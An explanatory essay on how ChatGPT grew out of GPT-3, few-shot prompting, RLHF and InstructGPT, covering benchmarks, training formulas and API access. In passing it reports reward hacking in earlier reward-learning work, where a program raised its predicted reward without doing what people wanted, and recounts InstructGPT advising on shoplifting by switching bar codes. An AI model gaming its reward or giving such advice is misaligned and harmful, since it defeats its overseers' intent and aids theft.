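# ChatGPT's release: a sudden public success built on gradual technical progress

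## What was sudden and what was gradual about ChatGPT

ChatGPT is a chatbot, a program that answers typed messages in ordinary language. OpenAI, an AI company in San Francisco, released it free on the web on 30 November 2022. In its announcement, OpenAI (2022) called the release a "research preview" and asked users for feedback on ChatGPT's strengths and weaknesses. The post does not read like the announcement of a major product, and ChatGPT's makers did not expect it to become one. Five days after the release, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, announced that ChatGPT had passed a million users.

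OpenAI made ChatGPT by further training a model from its GPT-3.5 series. It says that earlier model finished training in early 2022. The release lag (the time between the end of a model's training and its release to the public) was therefore between eight and eleven months for the underlying model. The lag was shorter for the finished chatbot because its training in conversation came later, but OpenAI gave no date for that last stage. Paying developers had been using close relatives of the same model since the spring.

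### Language models and how people reach them

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or part of a word). To write, the computer picks a token according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats. Training runs the program over an enormous amount of text and adjusts its parameters, the numbers inside it, to raise the probability of the token that actually came next. The usual measure of success is the loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the true next token, averaged over many tokens. The loss on a single token is 0.69 if the model gave it one chance in two, and 4.6 if it gave it one chance in a hundred. Loss falls very smoothly as models grow. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3,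 pointed to earlier evidence for this trend and noted that loss tracks performance on many practical tasks fairly well.

A model with this training and no other is a base model. It continues text, so a question typed into it may produce an answer or more questions, because lists of questions are also common on web pages. OpenAI's developer documentation page *davinci-002* describes base models as not trained to follow instructions. In *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models*, Ye, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave standard language exercises to davinci, the largest GPT-3 base model. When they deleted the word "Answer" from the end of the prompt, the share of usable outputs fell sharply on most of the datasets they tried, in some cases to almost nothing.

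One way around the problem is to put worked examples into the prompt. Brown and colleagues typically used between ten and a hundred, and called this few-shot learning, though it doesn't change the model's parameters. The other way is fine-tuning, in which the developer changes the parameters by training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of data. In 2020 this usually meant thousands of examples of a single task, such as translation.

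OpenAI later used fine-tuning to make its models follow instructions in general, mainly through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People rank several answers to the same prompt, a second model (the reward model) learns to predict those rankings, and further training pushes the language model towards answers that score well. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) reports that this procedure used less than 2% of the computing power and data used in the original training, so the company suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

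Researchers compare models by scoring them on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A model's score can depend on how the questions are presented. On TriviaQA, a collection of general-knowledge questions, Brown and colleagues measured GPT-3 at 64.3% with a bare instruction, 68.0% with one worked example and 71.2% with several. Since one model's score varied by about seven points on the same benchmark, a gap of two or three points between two different models should be read with caution. Scores are also less reliable because benchmark questions end up on the web and so in the training data. Brown and colleagues searched for this overlap, and marked or left out the results where they thought the effect might be serious.

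Before ChatGPT, people usually reached OpenAI's models through its API, a paid programming interface that lets a developer's software send text to OpenAI's computers and get text back. Account holders could also use the models without programming, by typing prompts into a web page called the Playground, but it was a tool for developers, and OpenAI priced and described it that way.

### The line from GPT-3 to GPT-4

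| Date | Model | What changed | Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2020 | GPT-3 | Base model with 175 billion parameters | Research paper, then the API |
| 27 January 2022 | InstructGPT | Fine-tuning of GPT-3 to follow instructions | Default on the API, after more than a year in beta |
| 15 March 2022 | code-davinci-002 and text-davinci-002 | A new base model for text and code, and an instruction-following version of it | API |
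| 28 November 2022 | text-davinci-003 | RLHF on top of the text-davinci-002 line | API |
| 30 November 2022 | ChatGPT | Fine-tuning of a GPT-3.5 model for conversation | Free web page |
| 14 March 2023 | GPT-4 | A new generation of model | Paying ChatGPT subscribers; API by waiting list |

Some of these dates are less definite than the table suggests. InstructGPT became the default on the API in January 2022, but an early version had been available there since January 2021, so counting from first access would move that row back a year. The date in the last row is more definite, because *OpenAI releases a ‘still limited’ GPT-4* (Guzman, 2023) covered that release on the day it happened.

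The March 2022 row is unusual. Analytics India Magazine dates the announcement to the 15th. OpenAI presented the two models as the latest versions of GPT-3 and of Codex, its model for writing computer code, and advertised their ability to edit text and insert new passages into the middle of it. Users had to ask what else was different. In OpenAI's forum thread *Introducing Insert and Edits Capabilities*, a reply apparently from OpenAI staff confirmed that text-davinci-002 had learned from newer data, some as recent as June 2021. In the family tree that Ye and colleagues drew up from OpenAI's later documentation, code-davinci-002 is the base of the whole GPT-3.5 series, and text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 descend from it.

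OpenAI began selling access to the foundation of ChatGPT eight months before it released the chatbot, under the GPT-3 name and promoted for a new editing feature. A week after ChatGPT's launch, AIwire (2022) remarked that OpenAI had not previously announced anything called GPT-3.5. ChatGPT seemed sudden partly because people who followed the subject by product names saw GPT-3 in 2020 and then ChatGPT at the end of 2022, so two and a half years of work looked like a single step.

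The two releases at the end of November are the most instructive pair in the table. OpenAI released text-davinci-003 on the 28th, according to *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* by Scale AI, which had supplied the human feedback for it. The Decoder's *GPT-3.5* quotes the OpenAI researcher Jan Leike, who wrote that the new model was rated higher by people "without being fundamentally more capable" than the model underneath it. Two days later OpenAI put ChatGPT, a close relative, on a free web page, and only ChatGPT became a mass phenomenon. The comparison doesn't cleanly isolate the effect of easier access, because OpenAI had also trained ChatGPT to hold a conversation, which may account for a good part of its appeal.

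Ye and colleagues offer some support for the view that ability changed little. They found that text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo, the model they equate with ChatGPT, performed about equally on most tasks across 21 datasets. But gpt-3.5-turbo is the version OpenAI sold to developers from March 2023, not the one released in November 2022. The tasks also included labelling parts of speech and classifying film reviews as positive or negative, so similar scores on them are weak evidence about how well the two systems converse.

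Fu, Peng and Khot (2022), three researchers in the field, wrote in an analysis published eleven days after the launch that ChatGPT's abilities went significantly beyond what many of their colleagues had expected. The surprise was therefore not limited to people who had never seen a language model. But Fu and colleagues say that the expectations came from the original GPT-3, which had left a rather weak impression. ChatGPT could be a large advance over that model and still a small step over text-davinci-003. Presumably the people who had spent the summer working with text-davinci-002 were less astonished.

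### Four kinds of jump

People who call ChatGPT sudden may mean any of four kinds of jump. A capability jump is a rise in what the best system can do that is far larger than the earlier trend predicts. An adoption jump is a rise of that kind in the number of users, and an investment jump is one in the money or computing power committed to AI. An attention jump is a sudden rise in press, public or political interest.

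A jump in capability, adoption, press attention or investment can happen without the others. Suppose a firm sells translation software to shipping companies. The best translation programs gain two points a year on a hundred-point test, and the firm's program leads the field at 80, exactly on the trend. The firm then puts the same program on a free web page, and within a week three million people are using it. Adoption has jumped with no change in capability. Newspapers miss it for months, since most of the users are teenagers doing French homework, and attention comes suddenly when they learn that a minister used it to read a treaty. Investors remain uninterested because free users bring in no money. Meanwhile, capability jumps without adoption or press attention at a university laboratory, which builds a program that scores 96, tells nobody outside the department and has eleven users.

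People who compare jumps across technologies often measure a jump by how many years the same gain would have taken at the earlier rate of progress. The laboratory's sixteen-point jump, at an earlier rate of two points a year, equals eight years of progress. The result depends heavily on the measure chosen and the period used to calculate the earlier rate, and the method doesn't work if there was no steady trend before the jump.

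Choosing a measure is difficult for language models because "what the best system can do" can mean two things: what a skilled user gets out of the model with worked examples and careful wording, or what an ordinary person gets by typing a plain request. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022), the InstructGPT paper, shows how much these can differ. Raters preferred the fine-tuned model's answers to those of a GPT-3 of the same size and design by a wide margin, while scores on public benchmarks hardly changed and in places fell. InstructGPT was therefore a small advance in the first sense and a big one in the second. Two people can agree on every fact in the table above and still disagree about whether it contains a capability jump, and much of the argument over ChatGPT seems to be of this sort.

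The record supports a modest claim of gradual progress, that there were several intermediate models between GPT-3 and ChatGPT and that outsiders could buy access to them while they were new. Progress was less even than this might suggest. Brown and colleagues trained eight versions of GPT-3, from 125 million to 175 billion parameters, and found fairly smooth improvement with size on most tasks. But the largest comparable model before GPT-3 had 17 billion parameters, so OpenAI increased model size about tenfold in one step. Ye and colleagues also found that later models did worse than earlier ones on some tasks, especially after RLHF was introduced.

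ChatGPT is cited on both sides of a dispute about how fast and how smooth takeoff will be, meaning the period in which AI goes from roughly human-level ability to far beyond it. A slow takeoff would leave time to study and respond to a series of intermediate systems, while a fast one might leave hardly any. Both sides can cite ChatGPT because most of the world encountered a capable AI system quite suddenly, while developers had watched its predecessors arrive one at a time. Gaining a million users in five days may be good evidence of how late the public notices gradual progress, but it is not in itself evidence of a sudden jump in ability.

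## GPT-3 in 2020: a strong model that few people could use

Brown and colleagues presented GPT-3 on 28 May 2020. It was mostly a larger version of GPT-2, OpenAI's model from the year before, with 175 billion parameters instead of 1.5 billion. The one notable design change was to how some of the network's layers process earlier text. OpenAI had trained GPT-2 on 40 gigabytes of text, according to *Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* (2021), which summarises a discussion of GPT-3 among researchers. For GPT-3, OpenAI filtered 45 terabytes of web pages down to 570 gigabytes and added books and English Wikipedia.

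GPT-3 was trained on 300 billion tokens. Brown and colleagues sampled the sources they thought best more heavily, so training covered Wikipedia more than three times but less than half of the filtered web pages. The finished model could process 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,400 words, and both the user's input and the model's answer had to fit within that limit.

### Prompting with worked examples

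The text that a user types into a base model could usually come from several kinds of document. If d stands for a kind of document, then

P(continuation | prompt) = Σ P(d | prompt) × P(continuation | prompt, d),

where the sum runs over all the kinds of document that might contain the prompt. Suppose somebody types "In which country is Cusco?" On a quiz sheet the next line is another question. On a page of frequently asked questions it is an answer, and on a travel forum it may be a complaint about the altitude. If the chances of the three are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 (invented numbers), the model will usually write another question. It may have picked up perfectly well from its training data that Cusco is in Peru. The formula describes the model's output and is no claim about what happens inside the network.

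A few-shot prompt changes the odds on d:

```
Lyon -> France
Osaka -> Japan
Cusco ->
```

Very few documents follow this pattern twice and then break it, so the model assigns nearly all the probability to "Peru". If the user deletes the first two lines, it no longer does.

Brown and colleagues had the problem themselves when they tried to get GPT-3 to write news articles. When they gave it a plausible first sentence, it often treated the sentence as a tweet and continued with replies and follow-up tweets. They fixed this by putting three real news articles before the new headline.

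"Language Models are Few-Shot Learners" reports how examples in the prompt affected GPT-3's score on LAMBADA, a benchmark that asks for the last word of a passage. Without examples, nothing in the prompt shows that the passage ends with the next word, so a base model also gives probability to words that would continue the sentence. GPT-3 scored 76.2% with no examples and 86.4% after a series of solved fill-in-the-blank items. With only one example, its score fell to 72.5%, perhaps because a single item doesn't establish a pattern. The ability to use examples well came with size, since the same series cut the score of the smallest model in the family from 42.7% to 22.0%.

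It's unclear how much of this is learning. The examples may only help the model recognise a task from its training, and Brown and colleagues think this must be the case for translation. They think real learning is more likely on artificial tasks, such as recovering a word with a random punctuation mark or space inserted between all its letters. GPT-3 recovered 8% of these words with no example, 45% with one and 67% with a hundred.

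### Results, and how they rose with size

The table gives scores for all eight model sizes that Brown and colleagues trained. The first two columns of results come from few-shot prompts. The last column shows how often people could tell a model's news articles from real ones. A lower number in that column means a more convincing model, and guessing would give 50%.

| Parameters | General knowledge (TriviaQA) | Two-digit addition | People's accuracy at spotting its articles |
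|---|---|---|---|
| 125 million | 7.0% | 2.0% | 76% |
| 350 million | 16.3% | 4.1% | 61% |
| 760 million | 26.5% | 3.5% | 68% |
| 1.3 billion | 32.1% | 4.5% | 62% |
| 2.7 billion | 42.3% | 8.9% | 62% |
| 6.7 billion | 51.6% | 11.9% | 60% |
| 13 billion | 57.5% | 55.5% | 55% |
| 175 billion | 71.2% | 100% | 52% |

Scores on general knowledge questions rose steadily with model size, while addition scores hardly changed over the six smallest models and then rose sharply. The largest model got 80% of three-digit additions right and about a tenth of five-digit ones. It was probably doing some sort of calculation, since a search of the training data for 2,000 of the three-digit problems found only 17, and its wrong answers often came from failing to carry a one.

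In the news test, about 80 people in the United States judged each model on articles of around 200 words. They recognized 86% of the articles from a deliberately bad model as machine-written, so they were paying attention. GPT-3's articles of about 500 words were as hard to detect as its shorter ones.

GPT-3 had mixed results against systems that other researchers had fine-tuned for a single task. It scored 71.2% on TriviaQA, above the 68.0% of a system that could also look things up. But that system scored 44.5% on Natural Questions, which consists of narrower factual questions, while GPT-3 scored 29.9%. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, GPT-3 scored 71.8 and the best fine-tuned model scored 89.0. GPT-3 did no better than chance on one of those tests, which involves judging whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

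Brown and colleagues acknowledged that GPT-3 repeated itself, contradicted itself in longer passages and had trouble with questions such as whether cheese will melt in a fridge. They expected that enlarging models that only predict text would eventually run into limits. They suggested remedies that included learning the goal of training from people and fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, which OpenAI later did with InstructGPT. The general idea behind ChatGPT's training was therefore published two and a half years before ChatGPT was released.

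### Whether anyone could have predicted it

In 2021, commenters on a published discussion between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano argued about whether GPT-3 was a jump in capability. Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, expects abrupt progress, while Christiano, who had worked at OpenAI, expects trends mostly to continue. The commenters disagreed over whether a competent observer in 2018 with charts of past progress could have predicted GPT-3.

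The commenter who thought so relied on the Penn Treebank, a collection of text from before the modern internet, and on perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss. A model with a perplexity of 20 is as uncertain about the next word as someone choosing between 20 equally likely words. GPT-2 had scored 35.8 and GPT-3 scored 20.5, so the loss fell from 3.58 to 3.02. The commenter thought the new score was on the straight line through the earlier ones, or slightly ahead of it. An opponent saw no reason to care about a number so hard to interpret, even if OpenAI had reached it two years early.

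The opponents were thinking about what the model could do for a user. They asked whether anybody in 2018 had predicted that a model of GPT-2's size would write as GPT-2 did, and that a further tenfold increase would let a model learn from examples. The first commenter couldn't name anyone, but replied that this was a far more specific question and that people hardly ever make such forecasts about anything. The lack of a correct forecast counts against a theory only if its supporters were making forecasts.

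One of the opponents explained the difficulty by comparing it to Go. A horizontal line at the level of human professionals on a chart of Go programs' playing strength shows roughly when the programs will start to beat them. Nobody knew where to draw such lines on the chart for perplexity. An observer could use the trend to forecast GPT-3's score well and still have no idea whether a model with that score could add.

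Accuracy on two-digit addition rose from 12% for the model with 6.7 billion parameters to 56% for the one with 13 billion. The defender of the trend was reasonably suspicious that the smooth quantity was easy to measure while the sudden one always seemed to be a matter of impressions, but partly granted that arithmetic was an exception. Developers also build models in only a few sizes, so one release can skip the whole steep part of a curve. GPT-2 was about the size of the fourth model in the table, and OpenAI's next main model, GPT-3, was the eighth.

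Some of the steepness comes from how Brown and colleagues marked the sums, since they counted an answer as right only if every digit was right. If a model gets each digit of a three-digit answer right half the time, independently of the others, it gets one sum in eight right. At 90% per digit, it gets 73% right. A fairly ordinary improvement per digit can therefore look like a sudden new ability, though it more or less is a new ability for someone who needs the whole answer to be right.

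The smooth trend is also limited as a forecast because it tracks loss against computing power and gives no dates. Brown and colleagues found that loss kept falling along almost the same curve when they increased computing power a hundredfold. To predict that GPT-3 would arrive in 2020, an observer also had to predict that somebody would pay to train it by then.

In April 2020, Yonatan Bisk and colleagues noted that a recent doubling of model size had gained only 1.5% on LAMBADA, and argued that growth by orders of magnitude was not the way forward. Brown and colleagues quote this argument in their paper, then report that GPT-3 beat the previous record by 18 points. Part of that gain came from better prompting. Given worked examples, their model with 2.7 billion parameters also beat the previous record holder, a model more than six times its size.

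GPT-3 was probably a jump in particular abilities, though not in loss for the computing power it used. *The AI Index 2021 Annual Report* (2021), a yearly survey of the field, describes the ability to do new tasks from few or no examples as mostly absent in GPT-2. GPT-2 scored 4% on Natural Questions, while GPT-3 scored 29.9% when given worked examples. Part of that rise came with newer data and worked examples, which the 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 model, slightly smaller than GPT-2, used to reach 9.7%. The rest came with size, in a single release. On this evidence, GPT-3 has a better claim to be a capability jump than the ChatGPT of 2022, but hardly anyone outside the field could have noticed it.

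### Who could use it

OpenAI sold access to GPT-3 through its API, its first commercial product, which launched in June 2020 as a private beta. Applicants filled in a form about their background and their reasons for wanting access, and OpenAI admitted them in batches, according to Educative's programming course *Accessing the OpenAI API*. The course puts the early waiting list at tens of thousands of people.

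Thompson's *The GPT-3 Family* lists GPT-3's prices from September 2020, taken from a Twitter post. One plan cost $50 per million tokens for the first two million and $80 per million after that. A larger plan cost $40 per million for the first ten million and $60 per million after that. At about 0.7 words per token, a thousand words cost about seven cents at the $50 rate. A company with a use for the text could easily afford this, but ChatGPT would later be free.

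After nine months, OpenAI's *GPT-3 powers the next generation of apps* (2021) reported more than 300 applications, tens of thousands of developers and an average of 4.5 billion words a day, but gave no total for sign-ups. If all those words went through the applications, each produced an average of about 15 million a day. Among the firms OpenAI described, Viable used GPT-3 to summarise customers' complaints for other companies, and Algolia used it to answer questions about articles in news publishers' archives. Many people must have read GPT-3's text this way without using the model directly, and quite possibly without having heard of it.

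OpenAI also reviewed every application before it went into production. Developers had to build in safety measures, such as limits on each user's requests, checks on who the users were, or human review of the output. A free public page for chatting about anything would have fitted badly with those rules, which may be one reason no outside developer had a ChatGPT-like success with GPT-3 in its first year.

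OpenAI ended the waiting list on 18 November 2021, which it credited to its progress on safeguards (OpenAI, 2021). SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI makes GPT-3 more broadly available to developers* (2021) mentions a new free content filter. It also quotes OpenAI as saying that "tens of thousands" of developers were using the API, the same phrase as in March, so these figures don't show whether the number had grown. It was still below 100,000, whereas ChatGPT passed one million users in five days. Developers in some countries, including Cuba, Iran and Russia, still had no access, according to AIwire's *OpenAI GPT-3 Waiting List Dropped as GPT-3 Is Fully Released* (2021).

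### Why the excitement stayed among specialists

*Understanding the Capabilities, Limitations, and Societal Impact of Large Language Models* summarises a discussion among researchers who found it remarkable that GPT-3's abilities came merely from a larger model and more data. Several expected the trend to hold for much larger models. One compared the effort to building a particle accelerator, because it needed so many people with different skills.

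The press also took notice. The Guardian ran an article by GPT-3 that told readers not to fear AI, and AI Business' *GPT-3 milestone marks change of focus for text generation models* still called it famous the following spring. But newspaper readers could only see what GPT-3 had written for others. To ask it a question themselves, they had to fill in a form and wait. The results that most impressed researchers were also hard to explain to the public. Most people don't know what a lower perplexity means, and a computer adding two-digit numbers seems unimpressive unless they know that nobody programmed it to.

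The waiting list doesn't fully explain why so few people used GPT-3. For a year before ChatGPT, developers in supported countries could sign up immediately, and GPT-3 still didn't become a mass product. It was a paid tool for developers, and at least until InstructGPT became the default, it worked best for people who knew how to set up a prompt. In March 2021, OpenAI quoted a customer, Abran Maldonado of Create Labs, who praised GPT-3 for not requiring technical experience. He worked with many first-time developers, and said the ones who did best with it were good communicators who had learned the finer points of prompt design.

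## InstructGPT: training GPT-3 to follow instructions

To get an answer from GPT-3, a user had to word the prompt so that the answer was its most likely continuation. OpenAI trained InstructGPT to follow instructions without most of this careful wording. Ouyang and colleagues show the difference with a French prompt asking for a short story about a frog who travels back in time to ancient Greece. GPT-3 continued the prompt with three more writing exercises, while InstructGPT wrote the story. The researchers chose this prompt as an illustration but did not select among the models' answers.

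### Learning from comparisons

Reinforcement learning trains a program by trial and error to raise a score, called the reward. It works well for games, where the rules supply the score, but nobody knows how to write a formula for a helpful answer. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues derived the reward from people's judgements instead. They showed contractors pairs of clips, one or two seconds long, of a simulated robot or an Atari game, and asked which clip was better. A neural network learned to predict the choices, and its predictions served as the reward. Each judgement took a few seconds, and the contractors judged less than 1% of what the program did. About an hour of human time was enough to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip.

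In *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), Ibarz, Leike and colleagues added expert demonstrations to the comparisons. They also observed reward hacking, in which a program raises its predicted reward without doing what people wanted.

OpenAI then applied the method to text. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained models of the GPT-3 type to summarise Reddit posts. People preferred the summaries of a model with 1.3 billion parameters, trained with human feedback, to human-written ones 61% of the time. For a model ten times larger that had only learned to imitate the human summaries, the figure was 43%. OpenAI therefore had evidence by September 2020 that feedback could make up for a large difference in size. *The N+ Implementation Details of RLHF with PPO* (2024) reproduced the work on Pythia, a separate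 family of language models.

Paul Christiano, who sided with smooth trends in the argument over GPT-3, co-wrote the 2017 paper and the InstructGPT paper and led the team behind the summaries. OpenAI took several years to get from simulated robots to a product and published the main steps along the way.

### The training, step by step

OpenAI first had contractors write good answers to about 13,000 prompts, then fine-tuned GPT-3 on these demonstrations with the usual next-token training. The loss on demonstrations held back for testing began to rise after one pass through the data, but human ratings kept improving with more passes, so the loss was a poor guide to how much people would like the answers.

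Next came rankings. For each of about 33,000 prompts, a contractor ranked between four and nine answers, most of them written by the model trained on demonstrations. A ranking of K answers contains K(K − 1)/2 pairs, so four answers give six comparisons and nine give 36. OpenAI used these pairs to train a reward model, a network of the GPT-3 type with 6 billion parameters that outputs a single number in place of token probabilities. Training lowers this loss:

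loss(θ) = −(1/M) × E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

Here x is the prompt, y₁ is the answer the contractor preferred, and y₂ is the one ranked below it. The reward model gives an answer y the score r(x, y), which depends on the model's parameters, θ. M is the number of pairs from that prompt, K(K − 1)/2. Dividing by M keeps a prompt with nine answers from counting six times as much as a prompt with four. E is the average over the comparisons OpenAI collected, log is the natural logarithm, and σ(d) = 1/(1 + e^(−d)) turns a difference in scores, d, into a probability between 0 and 1.

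Suppose the prompt is a request for a polite note to a neighbour about a barking dog, and the reward model scores one draft 1.4 and another 0.4. The difference is 1, so the predicted chance that a contractor prefers the first draft is σ(1), or about 73%. The loss on this pair is −log 0.73, or about 0.31, if the contractor does prefer the first draft, and about 1.31 if the contractor prefers the second. In the latter case, training shifts the two scores more strongly to correct the mistake. A reward model that gave both drafts the same score would have a loss of about 0.69 either way.

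Only differences between scores matter, so adding 5 to every score would change nothing. OpenAI shifted the scores so that the contractors' demonstrations averaged 0. Christiano and colleagues compare such scores to Elo ratings in chess, where the gap between two players' ratings gives the chance that one beats the other.

The last step is reinforcement learning. The language model gets a customer's prompt and writes an answer, and the reward model scores it. An algorithm called proximal policy optimization (PPO) then makes answers that scored better than expected more likely and answers that scored worse less likely. It limits how far any one update can move these probabilities. The model went through 256,000 rounds of this on about 31,000 different prompts, and no person had to read the answers. PPO raises the following quantity:

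objective(φ) = E[r(x, y) − β log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x))] + γ E[log π(z)]

φ stands for the parameters of the language model being trained, and π(y | x) is the model's probability of giving answer y to prompt x. The first E averages over customers' prompts and the model's answers, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score. π₀(y | x) is the probability of the same answer under a fixed copy of the model from before reinforcement learning, when it had been fine-tuned only on demonstrations. β, which OpenAI set to 0.02, scales the penalty for drifting from that copy. In the last term, z is a stretch of text from GPT-3's original training data, and the second E averages over such stretches. γ, which OpenAI set to 27.8, is the weight on continuing to predict that text well.

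For example, if training has made each token in a 100-token answer 1.5 times as likely as it was under the fixed copy, the penalty is 0.02 × 100 × log 1.5, or about 0.8. The change is worth making only if it raises the reward model's score by more than that.

According to Stiennon and colleagues, such a penalty keeps the model from settling on one kind of answer. It also keeps the answers close to those the reward model was trained on, since its scores are unreliable on other kinds of answers. Ouyang and colleagues found that human ratings were best with β at about 0.01 to 0.02, and poor with no penalty or with β at 2.

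### Whose preferences, and on which prompts

| Training data | Prompts written by contractors | Prompts from customers | What contractors added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 11,295 | 1,430 | A written answer |
| Rankings | 6,623 | 26,584 | An order of preference among 4 to 9 answers |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | Nothing |

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors through Upwork, a freelancing site, and Scale AI. It selected them with a test of how well they agreed with its researchers and noticed sensitive content. Of the 19 who answered a demographic survey, about three-quarters were under 35, 22% were Filipino, 22% were Bangladeshi and 17% were American. In a separate test, reward models correctly predicted 72% of the choices made by contractors who had supplied their training data, and 70% of those made by other contractors. The contractors agreed with one another on about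 73% of comparisons, so a reward model probably could not have done much better.

GPT-3 handled plain instructions badly, so customers seldom sent them, and the contractors had to write the first prompts. OpenAI trained a first InstructGPT on demonstrations alone and offered it in the Playground, with a notice that users' prompts might help train later versions. Those users supplied most of the prompts for the rankings and all of those for reinforcement learning. The contractors classified 46% of the customers' prompts as requests to write something, 12% as general questions, 11% as brainstorming and only 8% as chat. More than 96% of the data was in English.

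While producing training data, the contractors put helpfulness to the user above truth and harmlessness. This affected how InstructGPT answered a prompt about stealing from a grocery store without getting caught. GPT-3 had continued the prompt with similar questions, including one about getting away with murder, but InstructGPT suggested choosing a less busy part of the shop and switching bar codes.

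### What the raters preferred

For the main test, Ouyang and colleagues used prompts from customers who had contributed no training data. Raters preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT model's answers to GPT-3's in 85% of comparisons (±3 points). GPT-3 did better with worked examples in the prompt, but raters still preferred InstructGPT in 71% of comparisons (±4 points). To find a strong prompt for GPT-3, two of the researchers had each spent an hour searching, and the team used the one for which the reward model scored GPT-3's answers highest.

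The reward model's formula gives a rough estimate of how much a good prompt helped. If raters' choices follow that formula, their 85% preference for InstructGPT over GPT-3 corresponds to a difference in scores of about 1.7, and their 71% preference for it over GPT-3 with examples in the prompt corresponds to about 0.9. By this estimate, the examples closed about half of the gap. Skilled users could therefore already get a good part of InstructGPT's benefit from GPT-3 by adding examples, but people who just typed a request could not.

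Raters also preferred the smallest InstructGPT, with 1.3 billion parameters, to the full GPT-3, which is more than 100 times larger. The rankings and reinforcement learning accounted for much of the improvement, since raters chose the largest InstructGPT 73% of the time over a model of the same size trained only on demonstrations.

Contractors who had produced no training data favoured InstructGPT at about the same rate as those who had, so the preference did not just reflect the tastes of the people who trained the model. The result also held on prompts that customers had written for GPT-3, which should have suited the older model. On tasks such as summarising, where the answer should contain only information from the prompt, InstructGPT made things up in 21% of cases and GPT-3 in 41%.

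The evidence on truthfulness in general is weaker. TruthfulQA is a benchmark of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. Ouyang and colleagues say in summary that InstructGPT gave about twice as many true and informative answers as GPT-3, but elsewhere they call the improvement small. They also thank two of the benchmark's creators for pointing out that its automatic scoring had overstated the gains.

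Length may partly explain why raters preferred InstructGPT. In the earlier work on summaries, the models trained on human feedback wrote longer summaries, and Stiennon and colleagues attributed about a third of their larger model's lead over ordinary fine-tuning to length. The reward model could also learn undesirable preferences from the contractors. OpenAI had told them to reward humility, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT hedged so much. When asked what happens if a cannonball hits a pumpkin at high speed, it wrote that there was no way to predict this accurately.

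Another comparison suggests that the kind of data mattered more than the amount. FLAN and T0 are collections of public benchmark tasks that other researchers had rewritten as instructions. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each, many more than it used for InstructGPT. Raters still preferred InstructGPT to the FLAN model in 78% of comparisons and to the T0 model in 79%. Ouyang and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour tasks whose answers are easy to mark. Classification and question answering made up only about 18% of what customers wanted, while writing and brainstorming made up about 57%.

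### The alignment tax

OpenAI's first attempts at reinforcement learning made GPT-3 worse on several benchmarks. Ouyang and colleagues call this an alignment tax, meaning that training a model to behave as people want makes it perform worse on some tasks. The table gives scores out of 100 for the models with 175 billion parameters, all tested with worked examples in the prompt. The last column shows the version OpenAI called InstructGPT.

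| Task | GPT-3 | Demonstrations only | PPO without original text | PPO with original text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about a paragraph (SQuADv2) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| Questions that often need counting or arithmetic (DROP) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| Translating French into English | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| Choosing the likeliest next event (HellaSwag) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |
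| Judging whether a conclusion follows from a passage (RTE) | 61.4 | 70.0 | 71.1 | 76.5 |

To reduce these losses, the last term of the objective mixes some of GPT-3's original training text into the reinforcement learning. This restored the score on SQuADv2 and recovered most of the loss in translation, with little effect on the raters' preferences. It helped less when prompts had no worked examples, and the DROP score still fell from 27.5 for GPT-3 to 15.2. In tests on the smallest model, Ouyang and colleagues tried a stronger penalty for drifting instead, but the losses remained even when they raised β to a hundred times its usual value.

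RTE is an exception, with a 15-point rise in the score. This is weak evidence of improvement, since the test has only 277 yes-or-no questions. The largest GPT-3 also scored lower on it than a GPT-3 with 6 billion parameters when neither was given worked examples, so the test may partly measure whether a model understands the format.

### A cheap gain in usefulness

Ouyang and colleagues report that training GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days of computing. A petaflop/s-day is the work a machine does in a day at a thousand trillion operations a second. Fine-tuning GPT-3 on demonstrations took 4.9, and the reinforcement learning, which also used GPT-3's original training text, took 60. Together, these two stages used about 1.8% as much computing as training GPT-3. The figures leave out the contractors' wages, but Ouyang and colleagues say that collecting the data also cost a modest amount by comparison.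 They conclude that human feedback improved the model's usefulness for their customers' tasks more than a hundredfold increase in model size did.

This holds for usefulness as raters judged it, and much less for what the models could do. Raters preferred the answers of the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the full GPT-3, but the smaller model scored lower on HellaSwag (55.9 against 79.1) and DROP (23.9 against 35.3). Raters were mostly looking at ordinary requests, where they could easily prefer a weak model that answered the question to a strong one that strayed from it.

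An outside test showed the same pattern. *Training Language Models with Language Feedback* (2022) reports how well models could follow written feedback to remove offensive words from a sentence. The largest InstructGPT got 35.6% right and the largest GPT-3 got 38.5%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. An InstructGPT with about 1.3 billion parameters got 2.5%. This was a single narrow task, but it required the model to follow an instruction, which was supposed to be InstructGPT's strength.

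GPT-3 could often follow instructions, but not reliably. When Ouyang and colleagues asked it about a piece of code, it answered about half the time, but one of its outputs was a list of multiple-choice options instead. InstructGPT could follow some instructions in French and Swedish and answer questions about code, even though its fine-tuning data was almost entirely in English and included little code. It probably learned French from the original training text, and learned from fine-tuning to treat a request as something to carry out.

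InstructGPT was much better for people who typed plain requests and fairly cheap to train, but benchmarks showed little gain in knowledge or reasoning. The improvement reached customers in stages. Since January 2021, they had been using the version trained only on demonstrations.

### A quiet release

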